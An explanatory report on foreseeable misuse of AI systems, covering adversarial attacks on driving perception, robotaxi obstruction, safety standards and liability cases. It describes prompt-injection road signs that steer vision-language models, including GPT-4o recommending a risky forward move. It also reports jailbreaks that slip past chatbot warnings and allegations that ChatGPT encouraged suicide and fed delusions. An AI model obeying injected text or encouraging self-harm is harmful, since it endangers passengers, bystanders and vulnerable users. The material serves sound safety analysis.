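If a car has ten chances to detect a sign and remembers what it detects, an attack that hides the sign must work all ten times, so one that works 90% of the time hides it on only 35% of approaches. An attack that plants a false sign has to work only once, so even a 10% success rate is enough to plant one on 65% of approaches. Repeated attempts therefore make it harder to hide a sign, whereas they helped the attacker of the invented chatbot. These figures are only illustrative, because successive camera frames are not independent. Wang and colleagues calculate that some published hiding attacks, with reported success rates of about 50% to 90%, would succeed at most 6.6% of the time against a car with memory, even if the attacker had full access to the model.

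Memory can't explain the whole result, however, because the one car without it resisted every attack, and the car that two attacks fooled had it. Differences between the carmakers' models and the public ones probably also protected the cars.

The tests also took place at 5 mph, on a rooftop car park in sunny weather. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at that speed but under 5 seconds at 25 mph, so on a real street it would have fewer chances to read the sign and the attacks might work better. The team didn't test false signs on the cars, although by its own reasoning those attacks should be easier. In a car that only displays signs to the driver, a hidden stop sign causes harm only if the driver also misses it, which is more likely if they have stopped watching the road.

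An attack that fools one component may not change how the vehicle drives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites attacks that made a car's detector fail more than 70% of the time without changing how the car drove. But it cites another experiment, by Sato and colleagues, in which patches on the road surface made lane-centring systems steer out of the lane before a driver could have reacted. Lane centring adjusts the steering continuously, so its errors immediately affect the car's path. *PHANTOM* (2025) deceives cameras with road art that looks solid from one viewpoint, but it was tested in simulation, and Wang and colleagues' results give good reason not to expect the same success on the road.

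### Text that a vehicle obeys

Some experimental vehicles use a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and replies in words. Its designers hope that general knowledge will help it in situations with little training data. The model can also read any text in view, so a roadside sign can carry a prompt injection.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used a program to search for signs that would make a model issue a command the attacker chose. They tested GPT-4o and a smaller open model, InternVL2.5, on images for landing a drone and driving a car, and on a small robot car facing an obstacle. The table gives the share of answers that matched the attacker's command in scenes the program had not used to design the sign.

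| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing, images | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Driving, images | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign to one side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

The team also simulated complete drone landings. The drone always chose the safe roof when there was no sign, but chose the debris-covered roof in 92% of runs when there was one.

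GPT-4o was easier to misdirect than InternVL, the weaker model, probably because GPT-4o reads text better. In one explanation for the robot car, GPT-4o wrote that moving forward could cause a collision but recommended it anyway because the sign suggested that it was safe. InternVL gave the attacker's command in a third of the driving images even with no sign present, so an attacker would add less to the risk it already poses.

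Nobody tested these signs on a road vehicle. The robot-car figures come from photographs taken in varied positions and lighting, and they measure the model's answers rather than collisions. The attackers also knew the instructions the vehicle's designers had given the model and could try many signs on it beforehand. Simply holding up a sign did not always work. GPT-4o is now old, and newer models may resist the signs better, or worse if the explanation about reading is right.

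Making vehicles ignore text would not solve the problem, because road signs are text. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) illustrates this with edited photographs of real streets. An unprotected model turned right because of an advertisement, and in another scene it drove past a sign that closed the road. The paper's safeguard classified the advertisement as irrelevant and kept the car going straight, but a few examples can't show how often the safeguard would fail. The weakness is common among vision-language models. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites a benchmark in which misleading text lowered the accuracy of 99 such models by 26% on average.

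### Cars that stop for anyone

Investigators do not appear to have traced any crash on a public road to these deceptions. People can block a robotaxi without doing any research, and passengers have described this happening.

In January 2026 Doug Fulop was riding through San Francisco with two other people in a Waymo robotaxi when a man crossed in front of the car, turned back and began punching the windows. He tried to lift the car and shouted that he wanted to kill the passengers for giving money to a robot. Griffith reports in *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* that Waymo's support staff would not direct the car away while someone was standing nearby, and the software doesn't let a rider take the wheel. After about six minutes, cheering bystanders distracted the man, he moved away, and the car drove off.

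The man could hold the car there because it is designed not to move when a person is close. That rule protects pedestrians, but it also prevents a robotaxi from fleeing as a taxi driver would. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) asks whether the car should have tried to get away, even if it risked hitting the attacker or somebody else. Waymo's response was to keep the doors locked and stay on the phone. Fulop thinks this leaves passengers trapped, and he stopped using the service at night.

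Anders Sorman-Nilsson drew the opposite conclusion from a similar incident in Los Angeles, where five men on e-bikes surrounded his Waymo, banged on the windows and demanded that he open up. They left after about five minutes. He told Griffith that he had felt safe, because the cameras were recording the men and a human driver might have panicked or made him hand over his wallet. Both views are reasonable, since a locked car that won't move protects its passenger well if the attackers give up, but poorly if a man keeps hitting the same window. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) describes another passenger left in danger while somebody vandalised the car.

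Other attacks do more damage to the vehicles than to people. During protests in Los Angeles in June 2025, people spray-painted Waymo cars and set several on fire. On 11 July 2026, a man climbed onto a Waymo at a junction in East Hollywood, broke its windscreen and tore out parts. International Business Times' *Shirtless Man Arrested After Vandalizing Waymo* reports that traffic stopped on Sunset Boulevard, and that it was unclear whether anyone had been in the car. *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026) adds that the man faced possible vandalism charges. In Denver, police believe one man has thrown eggs at Waymo cars about 30 times since the service began there in September 2026. According to Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026), he first traps the cars so they can't drive away. Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*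 reports that the police aren't sure they can charge him.

We can't tell from these cases how often passengers face such attacks. Waymo, which provided 15 million trips in 2025, called Fulop's experience a "rare occurrence" but gave no figure. The Denver case also shows that one determined person may be responsible for a long list of incidents.

A stopped robotaxi can delay an ambulance as well as its own passengers. Futurism's *Protesters Have Figured Out They Can Block Waymos and Berate Their Passengers* mentions that Waymo's cars have blocked first responders, but doesn't blame hostile people for this. Robotaxis can block roads without hostile interference. On 4 July 2026, an empty Waymo in San Francisco caught fire after driving over a lit firework. The same evening, other robotaxis queued behind a disabled one instead of going round it, and SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through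 Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) reports that the jam stretched into the Presidio, a large park. Someone who disabled a car at a busy junction, or ordered dozens of them to one street, might cause a similar jam. Hostile interference could therefore foreseeably delay emergency services, but the recorded delays have other causes or no established cause.

### Misbehaving passengers

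Paying customers can also create danger, and a robotaxi has no driver to tell them to stop. International Business Times describes teenagers hanging out of the windows of a moving Waymo in Santa Monica. In another case, police detained two 15-year-olds after Waymo reported underage drinking and passengers shooting gel-bead toy guns from the car. Landymore (2026) reports in *Waymo Calls Cops on Passengers With Assault Rifle* that the company called the police in September after noticing two riders handling a rifle.

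Waymo discovered such behaviour by monitoring the inside of its cars, a practice that troubles privacy advocates. If a company stopped monitoring, it would lose its main way of noticing a rider with a weapon. Most of these passengers probably wanted to have fun rather than hurt anyone, and the teenagers at the windows mainly endangered themselves.

The people outside the cars are even harder to call adversarial users. The Denver egg-thrower isn't using the car, and nothing suggests that he wants to hurt anyone, although property damage counts as harm under ISO's definition. Fulop's attacker threatened to kill, but it was the robot that had enraged him. A maker that considers only how its customers might misbehave, or who might want to injure them, will overlook many of the people who stop its cars.

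### The pedestrian's game

Some people who hold up a robotaxi aren't hostile and just want to cross the road. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory to argue that pedestrians will learn to exploit cautious cars. It treats a crossing as a game of chicken, in which each side wants to go first but both lose badly if neither gives way. The payoffs below are invented to illustrate the argument.

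| | Car stops | Car drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian crosses** | Pedestrian 1, car 0 | Pedestrian −1,000, car −1,000 |
| **Pedestrian waits** | Pedestrian 0, car 0 | Pedestrian 0, car 1 |

If *q* is the chance that the car fails to stop, the pedestrian's expected payoff from crossing is

(1 − *q*) × 1 − 1,000 × *q* = 1 − 1,001*q*.

Suppose a pedestrian scores 1 for crossing safely, −1,000 for being hit and 0 for waiting. She should cross only if the chance that the car fails to stop is below about 1 in 1,000. If a human driver fails to stop 1 time in 100, crossing is worth about −9, so she waits. If an automated car fails only 1 time in 100,000, crossing is worth 0.99, so she steps out. The car then does best to stop, because stopping scores 0 and hitting her scores −1,000. Millard-Ball's model has the same outcome. In UC Santa Cruz's *driving change*, he explains that the pedestrian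 knows the automated car "will not be drunk or distracted" and will obey the law.

In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball (2016) imagines the result in 2050, with Manhattan gridlocked and children playing basketball in residential streets. UC Santa Cruz reports that he sees a possible benefit, a shift towards neighbourhoods designed for walking, but also thinks slow journeys through cities may put people off automated cars.

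The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* points out that the argument depends on pedestrians being able to recognise an automated car. If they can't, they have to allow for a careless human at the wheel. Pedestrians can already recognise robotaxis easily by the sensors on the roof.

A survey and a game give the theory some support. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises a survey in which 493 Australians reported a greater intention to cross in front of automated vehicles than human-driven ones in risky situations. In the experiment in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), about 85% of players bullied a self-driving car at least once. One player said he took advantage of the car reversing whenever he crossed the line. When the researchers programmed the car to punish bullying, most bullies stopped after a few rounds. However,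 the survey measured intentions rather than behaviour, and the game's players were in no physical danger.

In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) had 27 people each cross the path of a real vehicle 20 times. At each step the vehicle's software chose between full and half speed at random, with probabilities from a version of the chicken game, so that a pedestrian could never be certain it would yield. Pedestrians won 57% of the contested moments. This doesn't show who would win on a street, because the experimenter moved the vehicle closer after a pedestrian won and further away after one lost, which pushed the results towards an even split.

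The vehicle's top speed was 0.2 metres per second, and participants behaved as if a collision were only as bad as losing three seconds. Soni and Fox would expect people to equate a real collision with losing millions of seconds. They suggest that participants were also avoiding the discomfort of a vehicle coming too close. Three crossings ended in emergency stops, and the participants said afterwards that they had deliberately tested the human operator and would have been less aggressive without that safeguard. This is a small but direct example of what Millard-Ball predicted, since people pushed harder when they knew that someone would stop the car.

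Observations of ordinary behaviour are less alarming. *Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction in Shared Space* (2024) recorded people walking around a vehicle where there was no separate roadway. Pedestrians changed their path in 36% of interactions and stopped to let the vehicle pass in 7%, while people standing nearby made way in 13%. The table leaves out politeness, which may matter more than saving a few seconds. San Francisco hasn't become gridlocked with pedestrians either, but this is weak evidence while most of its cars still have human drivers. SFist also reports that Waymo's cars now drive somewhat more assertively than they used to, so pedestrians have reason to be less sure the cars will stop.

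Soni and Fox propose that cars deliberately keep a very small chance of not yielding, or come uncomfortably close to people. This might discourage someone who wants to save three seconds. It would be less useful against the man who attacked Fulop's car, because he wanted the car to stop and was prepared to stand in front of it for as long as it stayed there.

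## What do standards, regulators and courts require designers to foresee?

Makers of AI systems cannot prevent every harmful act by the people who encounter them, such as a stranger standing in front of a robotaxi or a patient misreading a chatbot's answer. Standards, regulations and court rulings limit what a maker has to plan for, and most of them depend on whether the maker could reasonably have foreseen the behaviour. They apply this test differently, so one act may fall under several rules and another under none.

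### Standards for medical devices

ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, defines harm, hazard and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Manufacturers must document a device's intended use and the misuse they can foresee, deliberate or not, and look for hazards in each. They must then reduce the risks, giving priority to safer design, then protective measures, then warnings and training.

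For the mother with the feverish son, a safer design would not calculate a dose without the strength of the syrup. A protective measure would block any dose above the maximum for the boy's weight. A warning to read the label would be the weakest remedy, because it depends on a tired person doing one more thing. The maker must also keep collecting information after release, so misuse it did not expect at first becomes foreseeable once it has been reported.

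IEC 62366-1, the usability standard, covers mistakes at the user interface in more detail. It requires makers to describe who will use the device and where, identify the tasks in which an error could hurt someone, and test the interface with representative users. This process may reveal abnormal use, but the standard does not cover assessing or reducing the risk from it.

Classing an act as abnormal use under IEC 62366-1 doesn't end the maker's duties, because the same act can be foreseeable misuse under ISO 14971. For example, a doctor might unlock the diagnostic function of a note-taking program, as Mindgard's testers did with Heidi. Perhaps no screen design would stop her, but the maker can foresee this and could add a separate check on the program's output. ISO 14971 also covers data and system security, and so in principle attackers, but makers need other documents for the security methods.

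### Standards for vehicles

ISO 21448 covers hazards in a car that has no fault. For example, the camera may work perfectly while the software fails to recognise an overturned lorry, or the driver may use the system in a way its designers did not intend. Carmakers have a separate standard, ISO 26262, for malfunctions such as a short circuit or a software bug.

ISO 21448 requires makers to consider both direct and indirect misuse. A driver who switches on motorway assistance in a city street misuses it directly, because the car may make errors there that it would not make on a motorway. Reading a phone while using the assistance on a motorway is indirect misuse, because it doesn't cause an error in the car but makes the driver less likely to correct one. The standard excludes cyberattacks and "feature abuse", which means deliberate acts that clearly violate the intended use.

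Under ISO/SAE 21434, engineers list what an attacker could damage, trace the routes by which an attacker could reach it, and rate how feasible each route is and how much harm would follow, including injury. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on components that learn from data, covering, for example, whether the training images represent the roads where the car will drive and how the maker will detect declining performance after release. UL 4600 applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. It also prompts the maker to consider passengers, pedestrians and other people who behave badly.

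| Standard | Behaviour it covers | What it leaves out or to others |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 14971 | Foreseeable misuse of a medical device, deliberate or not | Detailed methods for interface errors and attacks |
| IEC 62366-1 | Slips and mistakes at the interface | Reducing the risk from abnormal use |
| ISO 21448 | Foreseeable misuse of a car without a fault | Attacks and feature abuse |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Attacks on a vehicle's electronics | Honest mistakes, people who block the car |
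| ISO/PAS 8800 | Errors in a vehicle's AI components, whatever the user intended | Most analysis of drivers and attackers |
| UL 4600 | Misbehaviour in and around a driverless vehicle | Systems that a driver must supervise |

Neither standard clearly covers the driver who defeats his car's attention monitor. ISO 21448 may exclude him as an abuser of the feature, while engineers who apply ISO/SAE 21434 may not think of a car's owner as an attacker. Adversarial stickers on a stop sign raise a similar problem. ISO 21448 doesn't cover the stickers because they are a deliberate attack. Security engineers spend most of their effort on networks and software, but the stickers affect the car through its ordinary view of the street.

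The standards are voluntary unless a regulator gives them force. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recognises both medical standards, so makers can cite them when they seek permission to sell a device. A United Nations regulation that many countries apply requires carmakers to manage cybersecurity, and they usually do so by following ISO/SAE 21434. None of the standards in the table covers a general chatbot that answers medical questions unless its maker presents it as a medical device.

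### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from the system's intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. The Act goes further than ISO 14971 by including other systems. Its definition would cover a medical chatbot that takes its questions from another company's agent, which may leave out a symptom as a patient would.

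For systems that the Act classes as high-risk, three articles bear on how people behave:

- Article 9 requires the provider to assess the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and to remove or reduce them through design as far as technically feasible before turning to other controls, information and training.
- Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee effectively. The overseers must be able to override or stop the system and to stay aware of automation bias, the Act's term for over-reliance.
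- Article 15 requires resilience to errors, including those that arise from interaction with people, and to attacks such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause a mistake.

Requiring awareness of automation bias is a modest demand, and a provider could satisfy the wording with a training slide. In the Pakistani trial, wrong advice misled physicians despite their training. However, Article 9 gives design priority over training, so a regulator that reads the two provisions together could require more.

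Article 15 has a narrower gap, because it refers to attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's use or output. That describes the person behind the malicious software in the thalidomide experiment, but not a patient who jailbreaks the chatbot from his own account. However, the article's list of attacks is broad enough to include his input, and his behaviour is also foreseeable misuse under Article 9, so a careful provider would plan for it anyway.

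These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include emergency triage of patients. For AI in products that already need approval under EU safety law, such as many medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. For cars, the European Commission must take the three articles into account when it writes vehicle-approval rules, but the articles don't bind carmakers directly. A general chatbot with no medical purpose is not high-risk in either category, even if many patients use it. Developers of the most capable general models do, however, have separate duties to test them against attack.

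### Decision support and consumer chatbots in the United States

American law also starts from what the maker intends. In 2016 Congress removed some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. The exemption covers software that uses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline, to give recommendations to a health professional, but not software that analyses medical images or signals. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

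In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on these conditions. In the 2022 version, it expected exempt software to offer a list of options. The agency now doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. Software for time-critical decisions remains a device, because doctors don't have time to review its reasoning.

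The exemption assumes that a clinician who can check the reasoning will do so. The experiments on over-reliance, especially the one by Jabbour and colleagues, give reason to doubt this. A single confident answer also gives a doctor less reason to think about alternatives than a list would. But a list padded with implausible options would waste her time, which was a fair criticism of the older rule.

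Software that advises patients can't use this exemption, because no professional reviews the advice before the patient follows it. Most consumer chatbots nevertheless face looser rules than hospital software, because a product is a device only if its maker intends it for diagnosis, treatment or a similar purpose, and OpenAI and its competitors state that their chatbots are not for that. Despite such a statement, the FDA can infer a medical purpose from the maker's advertising and the product's design. A service that connects to medical records and interprets test results is more likely to count as a device than one that answers whatever people ask. But heavy medical use by the public does not in itself make a general chatbot a device, so disputes about those chatbots have so far reached the courts sooner than the regulator.

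### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone. He bent down to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 mph, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). His car struck a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

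Tesla blamed the driver, McGee, whose foot was on the accelerator, overriding the car's speed control. The plaintiffs didn't deny that he was at fault, but argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on a road it wasn't designed for and had led them to expect too much of it. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%.

Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, with $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. The driver's fault cut Tesla's compensation by two-thirds but had a smaller proportional effect on the total of about $243 million, because more than four-fifths of that is punitive damages.

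That same month, Tesla asked the trial judge to throw out the $243 million verdict (Fortune, 2025). It objected in part that the jury had heard Elon Musk's public claims about Autopilot, and it had earlier turned down a $60 million settlement (Electrek, 2026). In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused the request, holding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments (Insurance Journal, 2026).

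The case was still before the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit on 9 November 2026, when Curley (2026), in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, reported Tesla's latest filing. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to reverse the judgment or at least limit the punitive award to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensation, the limit would be about $128 million and the total about $170 million. The Washington Legal Foundation, a group that campaigns for free enterprise, argues in *Benavides v. Telsa, Inc* (2026) that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment.

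The jury blamed McGee for taking his eyes off the road at speed, but it also found that Tesla should have designed for drivers like him. Whatever the court decides about damages, that verdict undermines the common assumption that a designer isn't responsible when the user is at fault.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They allege that ChatGPT, which Adam had first used for schoolwork, encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also claim that OpenAI weakened its safeguards before it released GPT-4o, the model he used, and that its monitoring system flagged his messages but no one acted.

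OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* quotes the company's formal defence, which attributes the harm to Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". OpenAI points out that its terms prohibit users from seeking advice about self-harm. It also argues that Adam had suicidal thoughts years before he used ChatGPT, that he got round the chatbot's warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions, and that it directed him to sources of help more than 100 times. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

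OpenAI's terms of use are a weak basis for calling Adam's behaviour unforeseeable. The company presumably banned questions about suicide, and built the crisis messages, because it expected some people to raise the subject. Its arguments about causation are harder to assess, partly because the logs it relies on are sealed. If ChatGPT urged Adam to get help 100 times and also encouraged him, a jury would have to judge the effect of the whole conversation.

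No court has yet decided whether the families or OpenAI are right. On 30 January 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy ordered that Raine be coordinated with other cases against OpenAI. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 cases in all, while The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) counts 12. One San Francisco court now handles trial preparation and the questions the cases share, chiefly whether GPT-4o was a defective product. The families were still pursuing their cases there in December 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026).

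### Is a chatbot a product?

Tesla's case could start with whether the design was defective, because a car is clearly a product. OpenAI disputes that its chatbot is a product at all. American product liability law developed around physical goods, and a defendant can argue that a chatbot provides a service or expresses ideas. It may also invoke the First Amendment, which protects speech, or Section 230, a federal law that shields online companies from liability for content that other people supply.

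The best-known early ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida case over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy who had become attached to a chatbot. The judge was deciding only whether the case could continue, and let the product claims proceed so far as they concerned the design of the app and not the ideas expressed in it. The parties settled before trial. Lawyers disagree about whether the court treated the chatbot as a product. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says it did, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence side, says the question remained open.

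A California judge drew a similar line in June 2026, after a jury had found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a child. According to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*, the judge upheld the verdict because there was evidence that design features had caused harm regardless of the content on the platform. Meta expects the ruling to be overturned on appeal. The line is harder to draw for a chatbot than for a social network, because sycophancy exists only in the words the model produces, while an endless feed is a design feature whatever posts it contains.

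State governments are suing on grounds that depend less on what designers should have foreseen. On 14 October 2026, eight attorneys general filed suits accusing OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. A company that has told parents its chatbot is trustworthy would struggle to argue that their children were wrong to trust it. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, list dangerous medical advice among the harms alleged, along with encouragement of suicide and delusions.

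### When the user means harm

Courts have traditionally been reluctant to make a company pay for a customer's crime. OpenAI relies on this reluctance in three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that a chatbot isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The argument is strong for facts that anyone could look up, but it would be weaker if a chatbot had helped to plan an attack after the user revealed his purpose.

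The suits over a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, raise a different issue, because OpenAI had dealt with the alleged attacker before. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that the company's systems flagged her account for planning gun violence eight months before the shooting. OpenAI closed the account, and she opened another. The plaintiffs allege that safety staff recommended telling the police and that executives overruled them to protect the company's image, which OpenAI denies. A warning about one particular person gives a court a firmer basis for asking what the company should have done than the foreseeable fact that a few of its hundreds of millions of users will be violent.

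Medical questions can lead to the same kind of claim. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* describes a suit by a man who alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. Prosecutors had dropped the charges against her because they considered the evidence insufficient, so he would have to prove both her plan and ChatGPT's role in it.

A single conversation can also harm both the user and someone else. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself in 2025, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his delusions, and the two estates sued separately. In April 2026 a federal judge let the case from Soelberg's estate proceed alongside his mother's estate's case in state court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes the judge's reasoning that whether a model encourages self-harm is not necessarily the same question as whether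 it encourages harm to others.

### Misuse that the maker could foresee

In most American states, misuse defeats a product claim only if the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. California's standard jury instructions are especially demanding, requiring the maker to prove that the misuse was so extraordinary that it was not reasonably foreseeable and should therefore count as the sole cause of the harm. If the misuse was foreseeable, the jury may still reduce the damages by the user's share of the blame. Of the kinds of misuse OpenAI lists in its defence, "unforeseeable" misuse therefore matters most, because the others would usually only reduce what it owes.

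A plaintiff must also show that the defect caused the harm. Courts have often treated suicide as a separate act that breaks the link between a defendant's conduct and a death, though there are exceptions, such as when the defendant caused an impulse that the person could not control. The families therefore cannot win just by showing that OpenAI could have predicted such conversations.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whereas American courts are divided on this. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a court must consider its reasonably foreseeable use. According to the directive's introduction, this includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances. The examples given are lapses of concentration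 and the behaviour of children, which resemble the cases of McGee and Adam Raine.

Under the directive, a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage, but not because a third party contributed, even if that third party was an attacker who exploited a weakness in the product's security. In the Key Largo crash, the injured couple had done nothing wrong, and the driver, McGee, was a third party. Tesla's $42.6 million share was 33% of their losses, which were valued at about $129 million. If a European court valued the losses at the same amount, Tesla would owe the couple all of it and could then try to recover part from McGee. However, European courts usually award far less for an injury, and the directive does not provide for punitive damages.

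Under the directive, courts also presume that a product was defective if it breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. The maker then has to rebut that presumption. Once Articles 9 and 15 of the AI Act apply, claimants seeking damages could use a provider's failure to consider foreseeable misuse against it.

### Who should bear the cost

Makers argue that a person who ignores clear instructions should be held responsible for the result. In the Tesla appeal, a trade association of manufacturers argues that the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objects to any duty to add safety features that are not standard in the industry. Both arguments reflect a reasonable worry that makers will respond to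 liability by withdrawing useful products, watching their customers more closely or refusing to answer ordinary questions.

The plaintiffs reply that McGee was reckless partly because Tesla had misled him about Autopilot (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers adds that liability encourages innovation by rewarding safer products (Curley, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*, 2026). Both sides have a financial interest in their view of the law.

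The disagreement is partly about whether blame and prevention are the same question. American courts often test a precaution with a formula named after the judge Learned Hand, under which a maker is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden *B* is smaller than the probability of harm *P* it would remove times the size of the loss *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*.

To use invented numbers, suppose that restricting a driver-assistance system to suitable roads costs $50 per car per year in engineering and lost convenience. If this lowers each car's annual chance of killing someone by 1 in 100,000, and a court values a death at $10 million, the benefit is $100 and the maker should include the restriction. If it lowers the chance by only 1 in 1,000,000, the benefit is $10 and the maker may leave the restriction out. The calculation doesn't include the driver's recklessness, even though he may deserve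 most of the blame for a crash that the maker could have prevented cheaply.

The makers' argument is weakest when the victim is a bystander. McGee could have read the manual and accepted the risk, but Benavides had not agreed to any risk. The argument is stronger when adults knowingly defeat a safeguard that was hard to defeat and hurt only themselves. *B* is harder to measure for chatbots than for cars, because part of the burden falls on other users. A filter strict enough to stop every disguised question about suicide would also block questions from novelists and nurses.

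## How can one safety analysis cover both kinds of user?

Designers need to know the ways people might come to harm before they can judge which precautions are worthwhile. Hazard analysis is meant to identify those ways, but its older techniques were developed when the main danger was a broken part, rather than a confused patient or an attacker.

### Techniques for parts that break

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes three of the older techniques. Fault tree analysis starts from a known hazard and works down to the combinations of failures that could cause it. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each part can fail and trace the effect on the whole system. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), they use guide words such as "no", "less" and "late" to identify how a system might deviate from its intended behaviour.

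Suppose a health service runs an AI assistant that asks people about their symptoms and advises them to rest, see a doctor or go to an emergency department. A man tells it about his headache and fever but not his stiff neck, and it advises him to rest. Together, the three symptoms could mean meningitis. A failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) of the service would cover a crashed server or a corrupted database, but it would probably miss this case because the man's phone, the network and the software all worked as designed.

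Accidents without a broken part also happen in engineering. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose leg sensors gave false signals as the legs unfolded. These signals were expected, but the software requirements didn't mention them. The software treated them as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the ground.

The older techniques also rely on failure rates. If two independent parts each fail once in 1,000 uses, both fail together once in a million. That calculation works for parts that fail at random, but software failures are systematic, as Khlaaf (2023) points out in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*. They come from the design, so they can recur whenever the same conditions do, including when an attacker recreates those conditions.

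An analyst can write "patient omits a symptom" into a fault tree, and the HAZOP guide word "less" might bring it to mind. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Identifying hazardous system behaviour* advises that HAZOP may need extra guide words for autonomous systems, and that analysts should consider whether an attack could cause a hazard. These additions help, but a method that includes people from the start makes such causes easier to find.

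### Losses, hazards and control loops

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts ask what keeps the system's behaviour within safe limits, and how that control could fail even if every part works. The method has four steps, and analysts return to earlier steps as they learn more.

The first step is to name the losses that the people affected would find unacceptable. For the triage service, these include a death or injury and the exposure of private medical information. The analysts then list the hazards that could lead to these losses. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten. Three are enough for this example:

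- H-1: a patient with an emergency is not on the way to emergency care
- H-2: patients who don't need emergency care are filling the emergency department and delaying others
- H-3: someone who wants to harm another person has instructions from the assistant

The analysts state each hazard without naming a cause. H-1 is the same whether the patient forgot a symptom or somebody tampered with his message, so they can start without deciding whose behaviour to worry about. They then reverse each hazard to get a first constraint. For H-1, the service must get patients with an emergency on the way to emergency care.

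In the second step, the analysts draw the control structure. It shows who or what controls each part of the system, what actions each controller takes, and what information it gets back.

| Controller | Controls | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
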